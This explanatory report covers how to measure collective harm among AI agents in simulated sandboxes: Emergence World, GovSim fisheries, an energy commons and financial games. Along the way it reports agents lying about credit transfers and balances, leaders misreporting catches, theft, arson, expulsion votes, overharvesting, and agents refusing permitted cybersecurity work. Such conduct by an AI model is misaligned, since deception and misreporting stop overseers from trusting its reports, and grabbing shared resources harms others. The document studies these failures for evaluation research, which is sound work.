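# Measuring collective harm in agent sandboxes with outcome metrics and automated log analysis

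## What a sandbox records and what counts as collective harm

An agent sandbox is a controlled environment in which AI agents act on shared resources and on one another while software records what they do. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives a description of its situation, picks an action such as sending a message or calling a tool (a function that other software executes), receives the result, and repeats. A run is one complete execution of a sandbox, from a starting state to an end. Developers often use sandboxes with a single agent to find out whether a model can finish a task. Sandboxes with many agents can show how the population fares when its members share a budget, an energy supply or a town hall, and whether it fares badly in ways that single-agent tests would miss.

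Emergence World is a large agent sandbox, a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the four models. All five had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, so differences between them should come from the models or from chance.

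The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, many of which work only in one place. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs "compute credits", the local currency. An agent starts with three credits and can earn more by pitching its achievements to its neighbours, who vote on grants. It can also beg for credits or steal them. The agents can pass laws with 70% approval, and they can vote a member out of existence.

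### Event log, transcript and environment state

The event log is the time-ordered record of every agent's messages, tool calls and other actions in a run. The logs of the five Emergence World runs hold 70,489 actions. A transcript records one agent's inputs, its reasoning where the model exposes any, and its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" for the complete record of one attempt at a task, which is equivalent when there is only one agent. The environment state is the set of facts the sandbox itself stores, such as balances, stocks, votes and files, regardless of what the agents say about them.

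In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Emergence World has a case in which all three records matter. Two seconds after a transfer failed for lack of funds, an agent called Genome announced that it had sent the credit. The event log contains the failed call followed by the message, and the credit ledger, which is part of the environment state, contains no transfer. To tell whether the claim was a lie or a mistake, one would check Genome's transcript to see whether the error had reached it before it wrote the message.

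Log analysis can only use what the sandbox recorded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) names missing context as the most common obstacle to reading agent logs, and advises checking what the logs cover before starting any analysis. Emergence World discards any text an agent writes outside a tool call at the end of its turn, and the Grok agents ran on a variant without a reasoning mode. Researchers can therefore infer what those agents intended only from their messages, diaries and other tool calls.

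### How a group fails when nobody breaks a rule

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, built a sandbox small enough to follow by hand. Four copies of one model each play a small electricity producer with a surplus by day and a shortfall by night. Each can store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, cut its own demand, or request energy from the reserve. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own service running but do not mention protecting the reserve. The agents cannot talk to each other or see what the others have taken. Because the reserve is there to supply energy on request, an agent that requests energy breaks no rule.

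The reserve regrows like a fish stock, fastest at a middling level and slowly when nearly empty. In the harshest condition, the four agents' combined demand was 1.2 times the reserve's maximum regrowth per round. Over the first twelve rounds, they requested an average of 1.21 times that maximum across three model families. Each agent therefore requested about 0.30 of the maximum, when 0.25 each would have matched it. Each agent's excess seems small, but by rounds five to seven the reserve had dropped below the level at which it regrows fastest, and all four later had less energy to draw on. When demand did not exceed maximum regrowth, all three families kept the reserve intact.

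To check whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what a single planner, acting for all four, would have done under the same dynamics. The planner sustained the reserve. Much of the argument depends on this calculation, because if a group starves when there was never enough to go round, the outcome is bad but hard to call a failure of the group.

A collective failure is a bad outcome, for the group or for people it affects, that arises from the agents' interaction and may not be visible in any one agent's conduct. The definition includes other people because of cases like price-fixing, where the colluding sellers may all do very well and a measure of their own welfare would record a success. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate),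 conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where cooperation is unwanted, as in a market). The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the drained reserve a coordination failure, but it closely resembles a social dilemma, which Hammond and colleagues list under conflict.

The wording "need not show" is deliberately weaker than "does not show", because the individual agents may be flawed too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned collectives, but concedes that none of the studies it cites for this established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. For example, the energy agents together behave like impatient optimisers, but each agent may well have been impatient already.

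### Who survived in Emergence World

After 15 days, all ten agents were alive in each of the Claude and Gemini worlds. Three were alive in the mixed world, and none in the Grok or GPT-5-mini worlds.

The GPT-5-mini world comes closest to a failure without rule-breaking. According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the study, the agents in that world committed only two crimes, but all of them died within seven days because they did not take the actions they needed to survive. It is less clear that this was a *collective* failure. Ten agents that each neglect to recharge would presumably also die if each lived in a separate town, so a survivor count doesn't show whether living together contributed to the deaths. Full survival doesn't mean that things went well either, since every agent in the Gemini world survived, yet that world recorded more crime than any other.

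The count also combines deaths from lack of energy with deaths by vote. Emergence AI describes one agent, Mira, that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

The verbal labels are even less reliable. Akkil and colleagues label the Grok world "collapse" and the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction". But their rubric defines collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents remaining operational before the end, which also fits the GPT-5-mini world and the mixed world. The rubric also describes the population under dysfunction as intact. The researchers used their judgement to choose the single best-fitting label for each run. They could avoid this inconsistency by defining collapse as a population or resource falling below a threshold set in advance, and using code to apply it.

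Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern, but the specific numbers varied, and each of the five survival figures comes from one representative run. Comparing ten survivors with three therefore compares only two runs. The ten agents in a town are also not independent observations, because one theft or fire changes the prospects of the rest. The researchers used cheaper models available in early 2026 to keep a long experiment affordable, and newer models have since replaced them. Akkil and colleagues don't claim to rank models on this basis, and the flagship versions might have behaved differently.

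They also say that Emergence World is "not a sandbox", meaning that it is not closed. It keeps the logs and stored state that measurement requires, but its agents receive live weather and news and can search the web. Outside events can therefore influence the agents, so a researcher cannot trace everything they do to what happened inside the town. Operators can switch off the live feeds when they want a more repeatable experiment.

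### What code can count and what a model has to read

There are two kinds of evidence of harm in a sandbox. The first is outcome metrics, which are numbers that code computes from the environment state or the event log, such as the number of agents alive, the level of a reserve or the spread of credits. The second is harms inferred from text, usually by an LLM judge, which is a language model that classifies log entries or transcripts against a written definition.

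Code is cheap and fast, and it gives the same answer every time, but it can only detect harm in a form that somebody has specified beforehand. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, encountered this problem when studying agents that scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity exercises. Some of the agents seemed to be refusing the work. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few refusals, but manual reading found clear ones with no obvious keyword, since the models phrased their refusals in varied ways. Dubois and colleagues then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model apply them to whole transcripts.

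Emergence World makes the same distinction between hard and soft violations. A hard violation is a rule breach that leaves a distinct trace. Punching, stealing and arson each have their own tool, so code can count the successful calls. A soft violation is a harm done through ordinary speech or action. Agents send lies and greetings with the same messaging tool, so only the content of a message shows whether it is a lie. The Claude world had no hard violations, but it had more confirmed deception than any other world.

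An LLM judge can catch a lie however it is worded, but it costs more to run than code, its verdicts can change between passes, and Anthropic advises calibrating such graders against human ones. It also cannot determine whether a statement is true unless it is given the facts. An accusation of theft reads much the same whether or not the theft took place, and the Emergence World judge flagged some truthful accusations as fabrications. A ledger check addresses this by comparing the flag with the environment state to see whether the alleged harm happened. This works for claims about balances or votes, but not for boasts or insinuations about which the sandbox stores no facts.

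A judge misses some failures entirely. A judge that read the energy agents' requests one by one would have found nothing wrong with any of them, because the harm comes from their running total. Code that tracks the reserve detects the harm immediately, but its output doesn't show why the agents took so much.

### Precision, recall and false positives

A judge's flags are only useful alongside some idea of how often they are wrong. Suppose that agents send 1,000 messages, of which 40 are deceptive, and that a judge flags 50. (The numbers are invented.)

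| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of deceptive messages that the judge flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The 20 honest messages it flags are false positives, and the 10 deceptive messages it misses are false negatives.

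This judge wrongly flags only about 2% of honest messages, but two in five of its flags are wrong because honest messages are so much more common than lies. The judge is right about 970 of the 1,000 messages, but this overall accuracy is misleading because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 960.

Precision is easy to estimate because someone can read all 50 flagged messages. Recall is harder to estimate because, as Dubois and colleagues stress, reviewers must also sample the messages the judge did not flag. Here, a random 100 of the 950 unflagged messages would contain, on average, about one missed lie, so estimating recall accurately would require reading many hundreds of messages.

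### Whether simulated harm stands for real harm

Even a perfect count of crimes in a simulated town would measure only simulated crime. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are imperfect proxies for social ideas such as crime and governance. Press coverage has been less careful. In *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais wrote of agents that "descended into violence, death and theft".

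In the town, "arson" closes a building for four hours, and "death" means that an agent stops acting. Outside the town, such a death might correspond to a program that has used up its budget, which would harm someone only if they depended on it. The prompts also encourage some of the misconduct. Every agent's prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore its "influence" score, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The role description for the "conflict mediator" calls for physical confrontations. All five worlds shared these prompts, so the prompts do not explain why the worlds diverged, but they do make the absolute amount of violence a poor predictor of anything.

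Deception probably carries over better. An agent that holds credits but tells its neighbours it has none is making a false statement to get resources, and it could do the same in a company's budgeting system. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the drained reserve a controlled analogue and don't claim to model a real grid, but they expect its structure to recur where agents share a resource and using it now changes what is available later, as with computing capacity or emergency reserves.

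The evidence needed depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends choosing a target first, such as checking that a test works as intended, predicting real-world performance or surfacing dangerous actions, because each has its own burden of proof. The log and the ledger are enough to establish that a model lied about its balance in a particular town, but predicting that a group of such agents would cheat one another at work requires evidence from actual deployments. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called for studies of how well multi-agent simulations match real deployments. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* still raised the question of whether the Emergence World agents would do the same in the real world.

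## Measuring the depletion of a shared resource

A shared resource is one of the easier things to measure in a sandbox, because the environment state stores its level as a number. Much of the research uses the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim) or a variant of it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim as a common-pool game in which several agents draw on a resource that regrows. No agent can keep the others out, and whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the rest.

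### The game and its measures

In the main version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately requests a number of tons. If the requests add up to more than the lake contains, the software hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, until the lake is empty. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The agents learn what everyone caught and can discuss it before the next month. A run lasts up to 12 months, and the lake collapses permanently if the stock falls below 5 tons. Each agent is prompted to optimise its own long-run income, without being nudged towards generosity or greed.

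The sustainable harvest is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock at least as high as this month's. If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, the sustainable harvest is f(t) = h(t)/2, because whatever remains after the catch doubles. A full lake supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, which comes to 600 tons over a whole run.

Piatti and colleagues compute these outcome metrics from the stock and the catches:

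- Survival time, m = the last month t in which h(t) is above 5
- Survival rate = runs with m = 12 ÷ all runs
- Efficiency = total catch ÷ (12 × 50), with a maximum of 1
- Over-usage = number of times one agent's monthly catch exceeds f(t) ÷ (number of agents × m)

They also report each agent's total catch and how equally the agents shared the fish, using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

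Suppose that each of the five agents wants 12 tons a month, only 2 more than its sustainable share.

| Month | Stock before harvest | Total catch | Left after harvest | Stock after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The group catches 160 tons, so its efficiency is 160/600, or 27%. Even this low score overstates how well the group did, because a group that empties the lake in the first month still catches 100 tons and scores 17%.

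### The metrics GovSim grew out of

GovSim's measures derive from four "social outcome metrics" that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues defined in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Their agents, which were not language models, learned by trial and error to move around a map and collect apples. The apples regrew faster when more uncollected apples were nearby. If the agents collected every apple in an area, none grew back there until the game reset. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 time steps.

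Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so they used four:

- Efficiency: the total reward all agents collect, per time step
- Equality: one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total rewards
- Sustainability: the average time at which agents collect their rewards
- Peace: the average number of agents that are not in a time-out

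Piatti and colleagues kept the equality metric and rescaled efficiency relative to the sustainable maximum. They replaced sustainability with survival time and added a measure of over-usage. (Under the 2017 definition of sustainability, the five fishers would score 2, the average of months 1, 2 and 3, while a group that fished in all 12 months would score 6.5.) GovSim, where agents cannot attack each other, has no peace metric.

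In the apple game, a researcher who tracked only the stock of apples would have recorded a success and missed a fall in peace. As training went on, the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. Efficiency and sustainability later recovered, but peace fell because the agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples could regrow.

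Composite scores call for caution. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's measures into one weighted number for compact comparison, with most of the weight on survival and low over-usage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the measures of physical damage in their energy sandbox separate because, they argued, any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

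### Which months and which catches count

The five fishers complete two months and collapse in the third, so their survival time could be 2 or 3. In GovSim's results, groups that emptied the lake in month 1 have a survival time of 1, so the collapse month counts and the example scores 3. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) counts only rounds that end with the pool above its threshold, which gives 2. But its results list a survival time of 1.0 for some groups whose efficiency scores imply that they took about 117 of the initial 120 units. They can only have done this by collapsing the pool in the first round, so the paper's written definition would give them 0. The one-month difference matters little for a group that lasts 11 months, but it determines whether a group that collapses in the first month scores 0 or 1.

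Other studies define "survival" differently. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim without communication, reports survival as a percentage of the 12 rounds. The example would score 17% or 25% by that measure, but its survival rate as GovSim defines it is 0%.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, end a run when the first agent starves, even if plenty of the resource remains. The agents aren't told how actions translate into payoffs and must work this out from their own results and those of their peers. They can also punish one another and vote on norms. Each agent chooses an effort level, and its catch is proportional to both its effort and the stock, so a falling catch in this game is not evidence of restraint. The efficiency measure divides each round's catch by the optimal catch and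 averages the results, without a cap at 1. The five fishers would score 107% on this measure over the three months they fished, or 27% over the planned 12.

The biggest disagreement is about over-usage. In GovSim's formula, f(t) is the sustainable harvest for the whole group, so an agent counts as over-using only if it alone takes more than all five should take together, which is 50 tons in month 1. The agents in the example never take more than 12 tons each, so over-usage is 0% even though they empty the lake in three months.

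(GovSim's published figures don't quite fit this formula either. Groups of Llama-3-70B emptied the lake in the first month, when at most one agent in five can land more than 50 tons. Their over-usage should be 20% at most, but the reported figure is 38.7%. Perhaps the software scored what agents asked for rather than what they got.)

In September 2026, Rehm replaced this measure with group overshoot in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Overshoot is the share of completed rounds in which the total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity. The five fishers took 60 tons in both of their completed months, against a limit of 50, so their overshoot is 100%. Including the unfinished third month would lower overshoot to 67%, because its catch was only 40 tons, even though that catch emptied the lake. A limit of half the *current* stock would count that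 month as overshoot.

Rehm made the change because individual over-usage never exceeded 1.08% of harvest events in any run, so the measure was useless for comparing conditions. According to Rehm, it was informative for the weaker models of 2024, which tended to fail through greedy overharvesting. The newer models' failures look more like the example, in which no single agent takes an extreme amount.

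Overshoot has its own weakness, since a catch of 51 tons counts the same as a catch of 100. When groups of Qwen 3.5 122B could make their own laws, they overshot in 35% of rounds, yet all five runs lasted the full 12 rounds with no starvation and 100% efficiency.

### When one agent has more power

Group overshoot also doesn't show who is responsible, which matters when agents have unequal power. In Borah's sandbox, four agents share a pool of 120 units that doubles each round up to that ceiling. In the symmetric game, they all choose at once and can take up to 30 each. In another variant, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything left. In the harshest variant, the king also tells the others the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it.

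Borah adapts over-usage by comparing each agent's catch with an equal share of the sustainable harvest, f(t) divided by the number of agents, and reports the result separately for the dominant agent and its subordinates. All five fishers would exceed their equal share in the first two months, each taking 12 tons a month against limits of 10 and then 8. Borah also adds a leader extraction rate, the average fraction of the remaining pool that the boss or king takes after the others have had their turn. Across eleven models, groups with a higher leader extraction rate collapsed sooner (correlation −0.86). Compared with the symmetric game, survival rates fell by 34.5% under a boss, 72.7% under a king and 87.3% under a king who could lie. GPT-5 groups survived every run of the symmetric game but no run with a king.

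An individual measure can also indicate a problem when the group as a whole is doing fine. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple agents, without language models, on the GovSim fishery. Agents trained on a shared team reward sustained the fishery for all 12 months and caught 113 tons each on average, 94% of the sustainable maximum. Yet 16% of agent-months counted as over-use, because the agents had learned how much to take in total but split it unequally.

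An agent can also gain power by holding office. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests a variant of GovSim in which leaders propose a harvesting policy and report the catches to the group, which they can misreport. Each agent still decides its own catch. The paper keeps GovSim's group measures and adds the average catch of each type of leader, from altruistic to competitive. Elected leaders raised survival time by 128.6% and total catch by 55.4% compared with leaderless groups, but the catch was shared less equally than under a fixed leader whose prompt favoured the group's interests.

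In this variant, the software regrows the stock each cycle by multiplying what remains by a random number between 1 and 3, so there is no fixed sustainable harvest to compare catches with. At the average multiplier of 2, eight agents can each take 6.25 units from a full stock of 100 without shrinking it, but at a multiplier of 1, any catch shrinks it. The stock can therefore shrink in a cycle with low regrowth even if the group is prudent.

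### Survival rates in 2024 and 2026

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in the fishery and five in each of two scenarios with the same arithmetic (a pasture and a polluted river). GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo at 40%, Qwen-110B at 20% and GPT-4 at 6.7%. No run with the other eight models in their main results lasted 12 months, and on average these runs collapsed in under two months. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these findings.

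Rehm's study has the newest reasonably comparable results. It uses the same lake, with five agents and 12 rounds, but each agent needs 7 tons a round and starves permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five runs each. When agents had no power to make laws, 72.5% of groups sustained the lake through all 12 rounds with at least one agent still active, and 52.5% did so with no agent starving. Results varied widely by model. Every GPT-5.4 Mini group reached the end with all its members, while Claude Haiku 4.5 groups lasted 2.6 rounds on average.

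The rise in survival rate from 53.3% to 72.5% doesn't measure progress, because the first figure is the best model's score and the second is an average over eight models in a different game. GPT-4o has a survival rate of 53.3% in GovSim, 100% in Borah's symmetric game and 0% in the leaderless groups of Faulkner and colleagues. Survival rates depend on the game as well as the model, and small changes to the rules can affect them more than two years of new models.

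Rehm mainly studied self-government. Agents in the governed condition could write laws as short Python programs, test them and vote on them. Nobody starved in 52.5% of groups without laws and 75.0% of groups with them, though this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In a harsher version, where the lake's capacity shrinks until it can no longer feed five agents, the shares were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

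In the harsher version, extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each raised the share of successful runs to 27.5% (11 of 40). But Rehm's measure does not count expulsion as starvation. All 11 successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, while 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. As in the apple game, the resource can last because fewer agents are left to use it, so the number of excluded agents should be reported alongside the survival rate.

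The agents' approval rate for an expulsion depends on how the ballot presents it. When Rehm replayed votes on one such law, voters approved it 8% of the time if the preview named the victim and 55% of the time if the removal would take effect only in a future crisis.

### Taking too little

Groups can also fail by leaving too many fish in the lake. Piatti and colleagues treat this as a waste of the resource's economic potential, and they noticed that GPT-4-turbo tended to argue for catches below the sustainable limit. In Rehm's game, too much caution can kill agents. Mistral Large 3, playing without laws, had perfect results on survival time and overshoot, because it kept the lake going for 12 rounds in every run and never overshot, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived. Its groups caught about 29 tons a round, although five agents needed 35 and the lake could have supplied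 50.

Low efficiency does not always mean harm. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups scored only 70% because they took 35 tons a round, but that was exactly what five agents needed, and all of them survived. Efficiency also ranks a group that takes nothing (0%) below one that destroys the lake in the first month (17%), even though the group that takes nothing could start fishing at any time.

Whether a small catch counts as under-use depends on what the stock is worth when left alone. Borah's agents earn money from both the units they extract and those they leave in the pool, and a group earns the maximum of $1,440 by taking nothing for 12 rounds. In the symmetric game, GPT-4o earned more than GPT-5 ($1,052 against $925) but scored lower on the efficiency formula that Borah adapted from GovSim (81% against 100%).

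### Watching the stock before it collapses

A collapse flag is triggered only when the stock is nearly gone, but tracking the stock over time shows the decline earlier. After the five fishers' first harvest, 40 tons of fish remain. The lake needs at least 50 tons to refill completely, so the stock is already shrinking two months before the lake empties.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure depletion with the reserve gap. Each round's gap is the shortfall below the level at which the resource regrows fastest, as a fraction of that level, or zero if there is no shortfall. The reserve gap is the average over all rounds. With 50 tons as the reference level, the five fishers have a gap of 0.2 in the first month, 0.6 in the second and 1 in each of the remaining ten, for an average of 0.9. Unlike overshoot, the reserve gap reflects both how deep the depletion is and how long it lasts.

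In the harshest condition of the energy sandbox, the reserve was effectively empty by around rounds 14 to 20, depending on the model family. It had dropped below its most productive level at least seven rounds earlier, which leaves time to intervene. The depletion had little effect on the agents at first. They drew 93% to 99% of the energy they had to take from the outside grid in the second half of the 24-round run, so a measure of current service would have shown little sign of the problem for a long time. Once the reserve was empty, it could not regrow by itself, and the agents did not restore it.

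Greater reasoning effort did not reliably reduce the reserve gap. The gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it barely changed for Grok 4.3 and, if anything, rose for GPT-5.4 Mini.

An early warning sign does not always lead to collapse. Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had been given three months to settle on a sustainable catch. Survival rates fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, and the other four then persuaded it to cut its catch to a sustainable level.

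## Measuring inequality and total welfare

A lake can stay full of fish for a whole run even if one agent takes most of the catch, so researchers also measure how equal the agents' holdings are, usually with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when every agent has the same amount and rises as holdings become more concentrated.

### The Gini coefficient in a small population

For n agents with holdings x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

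G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × n × total holdings)

The numerator adds up the gaps between every pair of agents, counting each pair twice. Suppose five agents hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 credits, for a total of 20. The ten gaps add up to 40, or 80 when each is counted twice, so G = 80 ÷ (2 × 5 × 20) = 0.40.

In a population this small, one agent's wealth can change the Gini a lot. With the other four agents' holdings unchanged, the Gini would be 0.27 if the richest agent held 5 credits instead of 10, and 0.60 if it held 30. Akkil and colleagues warn of this in their own figures for Emergence World, where each town has only ten agents. They suggest that a Gini below 0.40 reflects a well-functioning economy, provided that agents voluntarily give each other more than one credit per agent per day, and that a Gini above 0.60 indicates substantial concentration. A change in one agent's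 wealth could therefore move a five-agent population from below the first threshold to 0.60.

The maximum Gini also depends on the number of agents. When one of n agents holds everything, the Gini is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten agents, 0.67 for three and 0.5 for two. Two agents can therefore never reach 0.60. Multiplying the Gini by n/(n − 1) raises the maximum to 1 for any population size, which makes small groups easier to compare with larger ones. This raises the Gini from 0.48 to 0.53 for the Claude world, which has ten agents, and from 0.59 to 0.89 for the mixed world, which has three.

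### Whether to count the dead

The mixed world started with ten agents, but Akkil and colleagues calculate the Gini over survivors only. This can make a population look more equal because its poorest members have died. If the agents with 1 and 2 credits die in the five-agent example, the survivors hold 3, 4 and 10, and the Gini falls from 0.40 to 0.27. If the two dead agents are instead counted as holding zero credits, the Gini rises to 0.56.

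There is a shortcut for converting one figure into the other. If m of the n original agents survive, then:

G(everyone) = 1 − (m/n) × (1 − G(survivors))

For the mixed world, this gives 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.59) = 0.88. This is close to the 0.89 above only by coincidence, since that figure corrects for population size but still ignores the dead. The Claude world stays at 0.48 because nobody there died. Counting the dead therefore widens the gap between the two worlds from 0.11 to 0.40 and moves the mixed world from just under the threshold for substantial concentration to far above it.

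Counting dead agents as holding nothing makes sense when assessing how all the agents that started a run fared, especially if some died because they lacked the resource being measured. Agents in Emergence World need credits to recharge, so a Gini over survivors leaves out many of the agents that fared worst. The survivors' Gini is better for questions about the current economy, such as whether one of the three remaining agents is rich enough to dominate the other two. It also suits cases where agents leave for reasons unrelated to their holdings, such as when an operator shuts some down on schedule.

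Expulsion is harder to handle because an agent may have been rich when its neighbours voted it out. Recording its wealth as zero then reflects what it can still use, not what it earned. An alternative is to calculate the Gini over what each agent received during the whole run, as the apple game does, so that a removed agent keeps its total. With either convention, readers need the number of survivors next to the Gini.

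When all the agents are dead, the Gini coefficient is undefined under either convention, because their usable holdings add up to zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Akkil and colleagues leave the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds out of this measure for that reason. Code should return "undefined" in such cases, because a default of 0 would record an extinction as perfect equality. A lone survivor causes a similar problem, because the Gini is 0 when calculated over survivors but 0.9 over the original ten agents.

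Leaving out extinct worlds also distorts averages over many runs. If a rule change wipes out the population in half the runs and leaves the others fairly equal, the average Gini may improve. Reports should therefore give the share of runs that ended in extinction before the average Gini, and state that the average covers only the surviving runs.

### Four ways to add up welfare

The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure how much the agents have in total. Five agents with one credit each score 0, and so do five agents with a hundred each. A welfare function combines individual outcomes, such as credits, catches or payoffs, into a single number that reflects their level and sometimes their distribution. These outcomes are stand-ins for how well each agent is doing.

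Four common choices are:

- Sum: add up all the outcomes.
- Minimum: take the outcome of the worst-off agent.
- Nash product: multiply the outcomes together.
- Atkinson index: find the equal amount per agent that would be as good as the actual distribution, and report how far it falls below the actual average, as a fraction of that average.

The Atkinson index depends on a number ε (epsilon), which the researcher chooses to express how much inequality matters. The equal amount is

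e = (average of xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

and the index is A = 1 − e ÷ average. When ε is 1, this formula for e breaks down and the geometric mean (the nth root of the Nash product) takes its place. The index itself measures only inequality, so a researcher who wants to rank outcomes by welfare should compare e.

Suppose that three agents could end a run with 2, 10 and 18 credits (outcome A) or with 7, 8 and 9 (outcome B).

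| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 24 | A |
| Atkinson equal amount, ε = 0.5 | 8.64 | 7.98 | A |
| Nash product | 360 | 504 | B |
| Atkinson equal amount, ε = 2 | 4.58 | 7.92 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | B |

The sum ranks A higher because it counts a credit equally whoever holds it. The minimum ranks B higher because it depends only on the worst-off agent, so no gain to the richer two could make up for the poorest agent's loss. The Nash product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one agent's holdings exactly offsets halving another's. Moving from B to A doubles the richest agent's holdings, but this doesn't offset the poorest agent's loss of more than two thirds.

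To use the Atkinson index, the researcher has to state the value judgement as a number, ε. If one agent has half as many credits as another, an extra credit for the poorer agent counts 2^ε times as much as one for the richer agent, which is about 1.4 times at ε = 0.5, twice at ε = 1 and four times at ε = 2. The ranking matches that of the sum at ε = 0 and that of the Nash product at ε = 1, and it approaches that of the minimum as ε grows. The right ε can't be calculated, but reporting results for two or three values shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

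Deaths also distort these measures. If a dead agent counts as zero, a single death reduces both the minimum and the Nash product to zero, so a town that lost one agent scores the same as a town that lost nine. The same happens with the Atkinson equal amount when ε is 1 or more. The sum, by contrast, can rise while most of the population dies, as long as the survivors get rich enough. An average over survivors is even worse, because it rises whenever a poorer-than-average agent dies. An ε below 1 avoids both extremes, but it seems simpler to report deaths separately.

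Changing the units of one agent's payoffs, for example by multiplying them all by ten, can change how the sum ranks outcomes but not how the Nash product ranks them. This makes the Nash product attractive when agents have very different roles, but it requires every payoff to be positive, so it cannot be used when an agent is in debt.

### Three scores for a simulated bank run

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, used several welfare measures side by side. They built three financial games in which cautious choices by individuals can ruin a group that would otherwise have done well:

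- In the bank run, 15 depositors choose whether to withdraw over 12 rounds. A depositor who stays to the end receives 1.114 per unit if the bank survives, against 1.000 for withdrawing. The bank has little cash and must sell assets at a loss to pay people early.
- In the debt game, eight creditors choose whether to demand repayment from a borrower or extend their loans. The borrower's assets pay out later than its debts fall due.
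- In the crowdfunding game, 15 backers choose whether to pledge money to a project, which needs 14 pledges to launch.

Seven models played each game five times under each of four sets of rules, with the same model in every role, for 420 runs in total. Under the baseline rules, agents could not communicate or make binding promises. The other three sets let agents commit to staying in. One used a payment from the bank (or borrower or founder), another used an unpaid agreement that the bank proposed, and the third let agents form a coalition among themselves.

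The success rate is the share of runs in which the bank survives, the borrower pays its debts or the project launches. Welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, including the bank's, rescaled so that 0 is the worst total for that game and 1 is the best. "Weakest welfare" is the lowest of the three games' average welfare scores. Fu and colleagues report these alongside three other scores and do not merge them. Averaging their results for each set of rules gives:

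| | Mean welfare | Weakest welfare | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.392 | 0.168 | 39% |
| Paid commitments | 0.613 | 0.507 | 68% |
| Unpaid agreements | 0.706 | 0.615 | 73% |
| Coalitions | 0.738 | 0.555 | 72% |

Under the baseline rules, 77% of bank runs and 83% of debt games failed. Crowdfunding failed only 23% of the time, because hesitating does not destroy what others have already put in. All three kinds of commitment raised every score, but the best one depends on the measure. Coalitions have the highest mean welfare, while unpaid agreements score highest on weakest welfare and lead on success rate by a single run out of 105.

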